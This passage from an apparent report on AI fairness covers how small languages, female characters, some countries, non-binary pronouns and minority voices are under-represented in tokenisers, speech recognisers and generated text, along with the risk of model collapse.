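The committee was probably right that closing the edition was better than keeping it. A language that people use every day in schools, newspapers and government gains little from an encyclopedia its speakers can't read. But closing the site doesn't remove the text from datasets developers have already collected. The size of the harm to models is also unknown. The reports establish that the bad text existed and that developers train on Wikipedia, but they don't compare models trained with and without that text.

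In October 2026 Wikipedia's editing tool began warning users in every language edition when they paste text containing hidden traces of a major chatbot. The warnings may reduce the amount of machine-generated text added to Wikipedia, although text from an ordinary translation program might not contain such traces.

### Why some languages need more tokens

A language can be at a disadvantage even when its text is clean, because of how a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens before a model processes it. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes, finds the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text, and joins it into a new token. It repeats this until it has, say, 100,000 tokens.

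Frequent strings therefore become single tokens. If the sample is mostly English, "the" and "government" will each become one token, while a common word in a small language stays split into several, because even that language's most common strings are rare in the sample. Script also matters, because many tokenisers start from bytes, and in the standard encoding an English letter takes one byte while a Gujarati letter takes three.

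Greenlandic poses another difficulty because it builds long words out of many parts. For example, *illoqarfik*, "town", combines parts meaning "house", "have" and "place". A tokeniser trained on English might start by cutting off "ill", which is an English word but not one of those parts.

*Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text can need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Companies usually charge by the token, so a user whose language needs four times as many tokens as English pays four times as much for the same request and waits longer for the answer. Models can also handle only a limited number of tokens at once, so a limit that allows a 200-page report in English would allow only 50 pages in that language.

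The effect on accuracy is harder to determine. Splitting words in odd places gives a model less useful information, but languages that need many tokens usually also have little training text, so either the splitting or the lack of text could explain poor results. In translation experiments with Greenlandic, splitting words at the boundaries between their parts did not by itself improve the translations.

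Part of the gap in token counts between languages is easy to close. In 2024, OpenAI released GPT-4o with a new tokeniser trained on more varied text. In the company's example, a short greeting in Gujarati went from 145 tokens to 33, while the English version went from 27 to 24. This reduced the ratio of Gujarati to English tokens from 5.4 to 1.4. However, Gujarati has more than 50 million speakers, and a vocabulary filled by frequency is unlikely to include many tokens for a language with 60,000.

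### Speech recognition for 1,600 languages

Meta's *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov and colleagues, 2025) is the largest attempt so far to fix poor language coverage in speech recognition. It covers more than 1,600 languages, including over 500 that no recogniser had covered before. The team combined public recordings with new ones from local organisations, which recruited and paid native speakers, often in remote places. Meta released the models and a collection of transcribed speech in more than 300 languages, with an average of ten hours per language.

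Keren and colleagues measure the character error rate, which uses the same formula as the word error rate but counts letters. The table shows how many languages had a rate below 10% with the largest model.

| Transcribed training speech | Languages | Below 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| More than 50 hours | 249 | 236 (95%) |
| 10 to 50 hours | 881 | 841 (95%) |
| Less than 10 hours | 546 | 195 (36%) |

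This pattern suggests that a language needs roughly ten hours of transcribed speech, far less than developers once assumed. It isn't proof, because languages with few recordings may also have noisier recordings or less settled spelling.

A character error rate below 10% is also a looser standard than it sounds. If one letter in ten is wrong and the errors fall at random, a five-letter word has a 0.9⁵, or 59%, chance of being entirely right, so about four in ten such words contain a mistake. Real errors cluster, so the actual share of words with mistakes is lower. Much of the transcribed speech for small languages is people reading the Bible aloud, and a recogniser that does well on similar recordings may do much worse with two people talking in a market.

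For languages outside the 1,600, Meta offers a version that takes a few recordings with their transcripts as examples and needs no further training. On 32 languages deliberately left out of training, ten examples brought the character error rate down from 26.3% to 14.4%. That rate is too high for subtitles, but perhaps low enough for finding a passage in an oral history archive.

On 81 languages that Whisper also covers, Omnilingual's largest model had an average character error rate of 5.6%, compared with 22.6% for Whisper's best version. But when Metzger and colleagues tested Omnilingual on accented English, it did 15 points worse than an earlier Nvidia system on unscripted speech by Koreans. Meta's report included no test designed to cover accents. Adding more languages evidently does not ensure that a system can handle the variety within each one. *Decolonizing Linguistic Policies in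 Automated Speech Recognition* (2026) makes the same point about Jamaican Patois and African American English.

### Who should control the recordings

Some communities that speak a small language do not want Meta or anyone else to have their recordings. The best-known case is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read sentences aloud, which produced about 300 hours of labelled speech within ten days. Te Hiku Media used the recordings to build its own speech recogniser for te reo Māori, the Māori language, and has since reported an accuracy of 92%.

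Te Hiku has refused to publish the recordings. It regards itself as their guardian, not their owner, and its licence allows others to use them only with permission and for the benefit of Māori. New Zealand schools used to punish children for speaking Māori, and the language survived because families and broadcasters worked to keep it alive. Given this history, Te Hiku reasons that if it put the recordings online, the companies with the most computers would gain the most from them and could sell Māori people services in their own language. When OpenAI released Whisper, members of Te Hiku's team objected that it had learned from more than a thousand hours of supposedly Māori audio, and asked who had given the company the right to use it.

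Baker (2026) reports in *Inuktitut AI technology still vital amidst global slowdown, Northern developers say* that Inuit developers similarly want Inuktitut technology to remain community-owned to protect against malicious uses of AI.

Keren and colleagues take these worries seriously but draw the opposite conclusion. They argue that leaving a language out is also a decision that harms people. Recordings of elders stay unsearchable, and young people drift towards languages that work on their phones. If the models are open, a community can adapt them without asking Meta, and the smallest ones run on cheap devices. Open data also lets outsiders check quality. Kreutzer and colleagues could find the empty collections only because the datasets were public.

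Both sides want speakers to benefit, and they disagree mostly about who can use openly licensed material. An open licence gives a village school and Meta the same rights, but only Meta can train a model with seven billion parameters, which supports Te Hiku's position. Meta's position is supported by the fact that the school can download the finished model, which it could never have built itself.

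A language belongs to everyone who speaks it, so one speaker's consent doesn't settle the question as it might for a photograph of that person's face. Meta's partners paid the people who made recordings, and those people presumably agreed, but it isn't clear that a few dozen speakers can give permission for the rest. It isn't clear that a broadcaster can either, and some Māori speakers may just want their phones to recognize spoken Māori.

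Te Hiku's recogniser shows that a community can keep control of its speech technology without getting a worse tool, at least when its language has its own broadcasters, public funding and thousands of willing volunteers. Few of the 546 languages with under ten hours of transcribed speech have comparable resources. Without an outside developer, their speakers may realistically get no recogniser at all. That makes it more important to agree with the developer on whether speakers can withdraw their recordings, who may use them commercially, and whether the community gets a working tool in return.

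## Groups that go missing from generated text

The lift measure in StereoTales can miss a general shortage of some groups, such as female characters. Researchers find such gaps by generating many texts and counting who appears, but the counts don't show who should have appeared.

### Female characters in animal stories

In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) asked six language models to continue, in up to three sentences, a story that begins with a talking animal announcing that it must go somewhere. The animal was a bear, bird, cat, dog, mouse, pig or rabbit, it went to a farm, kitchen, river or store, and nothing in the prompt indicated its sex. The researchers ran every combination 50 times at each of two or three levels of randomness, which produced 23,800 stories. A program then found the pronouns that referred to the animal.

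The animal was "it" or had no pronoun in 57.2% of the stories, "he" in 40.6% (9,673 males) and "she" in 2.2% (513 females). The true number of females may be lower, because in a check of 200 stories, about a fifth of the animals the program had labelled female were not.

Walsh had already worked with journalists on The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025), which contains two useful comparisons. One covers more than 800 animals in about 300 popular children's books, and the other is a survey in which some 1,300 people continued the river version of the story. The table gives percentages, and the last column includes only animals called "he" or "she".

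| Source of the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Male | Female | Female share of "he" and "she" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children's books | 2.6 | 66.1 | 31.3 | 32 |
| People | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 | 25 |
| Olmo 3 | 85.3 | 11.5 | 3.2 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 40.2 | 2.8 | 7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 | 3 |
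| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 71.9 | 27.9 | 0.2 | 1 |

Finkley and colleagues report that the models were six times less likely than people to write a female animal, but this compares all the models' stories with people's river stories. In the models' river stories, 2.8% of the animals were female, which gives a fairer figure of about five times. The people were readers of The Pudding who could win merchandise by taking part, and more of them identified as female than as male, so they don't represent the public. The books are also much longer than the three-sentence stories, which makes pronouns harder to avoid.

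More than half of the models' female animals were cats. Only 8 of 3,400 bears and 19 of 3,400 dogs were female, whereas people made 11.2% of their bears and 12.7% of their dogs female. The models almost always referred to birds as "it" or "the bird". Mistral's model wrote nine female animals in 4,200 stories, all of them cats. Claude was the only model to write at least one female of every species.

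### Whether the shortage is erasure

Liu and colleagues argue that anyone measuring erasure must first specify six things. Erasure has then occurred if the target is less prominent in the output than in an alternative that does less to repeat an unjust or otherwise undesirable pattern.

| Part of the definition | Meaning | In the animal stories |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Who or what may be missing | Female characters |
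| Object of analysis | Where to look | Pronouns for the main animal in all 23,800 stories |
| Background conditions | The existing pattern that output should not repeat | Children's stories in which most animals are male |
| Base knowledge | What the output should reflect | The prompt, and general knowledge of animals and stories |
| Alternative | A better output to compare with | Stories with a larger share of female animals |
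| De-emphasis | How the target loses prominence | "He", "it" or "the bear" where the alternative has "she" |

Three of these parts are fairly uncontroversial here. Anyone can recount the pronouns, so the object of analysis and the de-emphasis are mostly matters of fact once somebody has chosen the target and the alternative. The base knowledge is also simple, because this prompt leaves the animal's sex open and "she" would be as faithful to it as "he". By contrast, omitting a nationality from a news summary is not a fault if the article never mentioned it.

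The background conditions require a value judgement, because someone has to think it is bad for children to read mostly about male animals. Some evidence suggests that the pattern is persistent. Finkley and colleagues cite research by McCabe and others which found that female human characters became steadily more common in children's books during the 20th century, while female animals did not.

The choice of standard matters most. If the standard is people's stories, which are themselves skewed, 13% female animals would be enough. If it is the books, the figure is 31%, and someone who wants equality would ask for as many females as males. The models fall far short of all three, so each standard shows erasure, though to a different degree. But someone might prefer stories that never mention an animal's sex. By that standard, the problem is that 40.6% of animals are called "he", and adding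 more females would make it worse.

Finkley and colleagues reject that last option and want models to write a more even mix of male, female, non-binary and unspecified characters. This seems safer for talking animals than it was for Google's pictures of German soldiers, since a bear in an invented story can be either sex.

The harm exists only across many stories, because a single story with a male pig doesn't erase anyone. But Liu and colleagues stress that one output can sometimes be enough. In their example, a news report says that police officers shot a man dead, and a summary of it calls his death an "officer-involved shooting". The report establishes the facts, so a reader can compare the summary with it directly.

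### How sampling can remove a minority

A group can be rarer in a model's output than in its training data even if the model has learned the data perfectly. In pretraining, the loss for each word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. If "she" comes next in 10% of similar sentences and the model gives it probability q, the average loss is

−0.1 log q − 0.9 log(1 − q)

which is lowest when q is exactly 0.1. So this kind of training favours matching the proportions in the text.

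The program that generates text may then alter those proportions. It usually has a setting called temperature, T, which changes the probability pᵢ of each possible word to

pᵢ^(1/T) / sum over all words j of pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and lower values favour likely words. Suppose a model gives one group a probability of 10% and another 90%. A temperature of 0.5 squares both probabilities, to 0.01 and 0.81, and rescales them to add up to 1. The first group's probability falls to 0.01 / 0.82, or 1.2%, a loss of nearly nine-tenths, though neither the data nor the model has changed.

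Developers have good reasons to use low temperatures. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, points out that uniform answers are desirable when a question has one correct answer, as when a user asks for the capital of France. Uniform answers do harm when a vague prompt leaves the model to invent people, because the answers converge on the majority.

Sampling does not explain the missing female animals. Finkley and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.5 to 1.25, using 0.5 only with Mistral's model, and found little difference. Five of the six models ran at a temperature of 1, which leaves the probabilities unchanged, and still wrote hardly any females. The models must already have given "she" a low probability.

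The researchers suspect that developers train models to use neutral language to avoid gender bias. In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Walsh calls this a hypothesis, since most of the models are proprietary and outsiders can only test their output. The river stories give it some support. The models used "she" 79% less often than people did, but "he" only 21% less often, so the extra neutral language seems to have replaced mainly female characters.

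But neutral language can't fully explain why some models make almost every gendered animal male. Olmo 3 used neutral language more than any other model, yet 22% of its gendered animals were female, close to the figure for people. GPT-5.1 used it least, and only 3% of its gendered animals were female. If avoiding gender removed the females, we would expect Olmo 3 to have the smaller share.

Olmo 3 could help settle this because its developers publish its training data. Researchers could count how often the pretraining text calls animals "she", then compare successive versions of the model, as Vo and colleagues did. If "it" became common only after alignment training, the hypothesis would look much stronger, at least for Olmo.

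### Countries that models seldom mention

The evidence about countries points more clearly to the training data. In *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023) tested ten models, from GPT-2 to reproductions of Meta's LLaMA, on 955 variants of the phrase "I live in". For 127 countries, they compared the probability a model gave the country's name with the country's share of English speakers. They counted a country as erased if its share of speakers was more than three times the model's probability.

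GPT-2 gave "Canada" nine times the probability of "Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda fell below the threshold for erasure in all ten models. Another 17 countries fell below it in at least one model, and 105 never did.

To measure how severe the erasure was, the researchers added up, over the erased countries,

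share of speakers × log (share of speakers / model's probability)

A country with 10% of the speakers and 2% of the model's probability would add 0.1 × log 5, or about 0.16, to the score. The model GPT-NeoX had a total score of 0.46. Schwöbel and colleagues then counted how often each country's name appeared in the Pile, the model's training data. The model's score fell to 0.08 when they compared it with those counts instead of the numbers of speakers. The counts scored 0.46 against the numbers of speakers, the same as the model.

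GPT-NeoX therefore seems to have copied the imbalance in its data without making it much worse. The match is very close, but the researchers acknowledge that it is only a correlation, because they didn't change the data. The tokeniser may also contribute, since names it splits into several tokens, such as "Uganda", tend to get lower probabilities. Low temperatures and similar settings would make these countries even rarer in the text users see.

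The researchers also trained a small version of GPT-2 further to directly lower its erasure score. This greatly reduced erasure on prompts held back from the training, but less when they used unfamiliar verbs. The model became about 5% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text.

Liu and colleagues question the standard used in this repair. They see no clear reason why a model's probabilities should match the number of English speakers rather than, for instance, where the model's users live. They also ask whether the study measures the erasure of countries or of the English speakers in them. These objections matter for the exact scores but less for Pakistan, whose gap with Canada would be even wider if we counted whole populations. However, a standard based on the models' users might well favour Canada.

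### Pronouns too rare to learn

Some non-binary people use "they" for themselves, and some use newer pronouns such as "xe" or "ze". *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021) counted how often such pronouns appear in English Wikipedia. It also tested BERT, the 2018 language model, on pairs of sentences. The first sentence showed which pronoun a person used, as in "Alex went to the hospital for xir appointment", and BERT had to fill in the missing pronoun in the second.

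| Pronoun | Occurrences in Wikipedia | BERT's accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| he | 15 million | 86 |
| she | 4.8 million | 79 |
| they | 4.9 million | 52 |
| xe | 4,500 | 0 |
| ze | 7,400 | 0 |

The counts overstate how much a model could learn about nonbinary pronouns, because most uses of "they" are plural, "Xe" was usually the name of an organisation, and "ze" was usually a Polish word. The model's design added to the problem of rare words in the text. BERT's vocabulary didn't contain "xe" or "ze" as whole words, which made its failure on them almost inevitable.

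Later models do much better. Tang, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Do They Understand Them?*, updated a 2023 test that states a person's pronouns and then leaves a gap to fill. In the original test, models averaged 7.6% on the newer pronouns. In the updated version, GPT-4o scored between 95% and 99% on each of eight sets of newer pronouns, and Claude 4 Sonnet scored between 93% and 100%. DeepSeek-V3 scored as low as 1.2% on one set, but it also scored only 21% on "he", so it probably had trouble with the test's format. When the prompt included a few solved examples, it scored at least 72% on every pronoun.

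*Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that many models, including Llama 2 and 3, still tended to replace the newer pronouns with "he" or "she". But the best results suggest that a model can use a word that is rare in its training data, as long as the prompt supplies it.

These tests don't measure whether a model ever writes about non-binary people without being told to. The animal stories suggest that models rarely do, though pronouns are an imperfect guide because not all non-binary people use "they". People used "they" for the animal in about 3% of their stories, while the models used it for a single character in two stories out of 23,800.

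### Simulated respondents who are too alike

A group can appear in generated text and still lose most of its variety. This matters because some researchers and companies now use language models in place of survey respondents. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compared answers from 3,200 people with answers from four models. The models answered as an American with one of 16 identities, such as a Black woman, a baby boomer or a person with impaired vision. The questions were open-ended, on topics such as immigration or what it is like to be a woman in American society.

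For each identity and question, the researchers collected 100 answers from each model. By nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than people's. When the researchers sorted answers onto a five-point scale, those from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to fall on only three points. When the models were prompted to speak as non-binary people, their answers often described how hard it is to have their pronouns ignored. Non-binary participants gave more varied accounts, and one explained that they used both "he" and "they".

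Raising the temperature did not fix this. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to write nonsense, but its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures. The fourth measure counted unusual word combinations, which are common in nonsense.

Wang and colleagues blame the training loss, which they say rewards models for producing the most likely text. That explanation is incomplete at best, because the usual loss is lowest when a model matches the whole range of answers in its data. Alignment training is a more likely cause for the GPT models, and Wang and colleagues suspect it too. It would fit Vo and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3 repeated its answers much more often by the end of training. However, a model whose developers had removed moralising responses from its later training data also gave answers that were too uniform. That model had still learned from machine-written conversations,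 so the cause remains uncertain.

Some of the simulated answers also resembled what outsiders imagine about a group more than what its members say. When GPT-4 answered a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, its answer began with a remark about not being able to fully see pictures of crowds at the border. On the question about life in America, answers for people with impaired vision were significantly closer to outsiders' imitations than to members' own answers in 18 of 24 comparisons, and answers for non-binary people were in 16.

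The researchers offer a more convincing explanation, which is that writers seldom state their identity when they write about something else, so text that mentions blindness is often about blind people instead of by them. Consistent with this explanation, giving the models a name such as Darnell Pierre often produced answers closer to those of real Black participants than the label "Black man" did. The models date from mid-2023, and newer ones may behave differently.

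### Training on generated text

Generated text ends up on the web, where developers collect it to train new models. Dev et al. and Schwöbel et al. warn of a cycle in which a model leaves a group out, people publish the model's output, and the next model's training data includes even less about that group.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, studied what happens when this repeats over several generations of models. Rare cases tend to disappear first, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a group appears in 1 of every 1,000 stories that a model writes, and a developer trains the next model on 1,000 of them. The chance that none of those stories includes the group is

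0.999^1,000 ≈ 37%

If that happens, the new model has no examples of the group, and no later model trained only on its output can bring the group back. A group that appears in 10% of stories has practically no chance of vanishing this way.

Real training sets are far larger than 1,000 stories, so chance alone would remove only extremely rare cases. A low sampling temperature can speed up the loss. At a temperature of 0.5, a group with 10% of the probability falls to 1.2% in the first model's output. If the next model learns that share exactly and is also sampled at 0.5, the group falls to about 0.015%.

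Common patterns eventually degrade too. According to Scimex's *Using AI to train AI could cause them to collapse*, nearly all the language models that Shumailov and colleagues retrained on generated text tended to repeat phrases. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) cites an argument that small languages and marginalised communities may be affected earlier and more severely because they are rarer in the data.

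The main counterargument is that developers can keep training on human writing. The proofs that collapse is inevitable assume that each generation learns only from generated text. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) reviews several studies that found that adding generated text to the original data, rather than replacing it, prevents complete collapse.

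An invented example shows how much this helps. Suppose a group makes up 10% of the original text, and every model writes about it half as often as its training text does. If each model learns only from the last one's output, the group's share of the output falls to 5%, then 2.5%, and drops below 0.1% after seven rounds. If half of every training set is original text instead, the group's share s of the training text settles where

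s = 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × s/2

which gives 6.7%. The models' output then stays at about 3.3%. The group survives, but with a third of its original share, so preventing collapse is not the same as preventing under-representation.

Mixing human writing into training data also works only if developers can find enough of it, which is easy in English. It is harder in Greenlandic, where machine translation filled much of Wikipedia, because text that looks human-written may be machine-translated.
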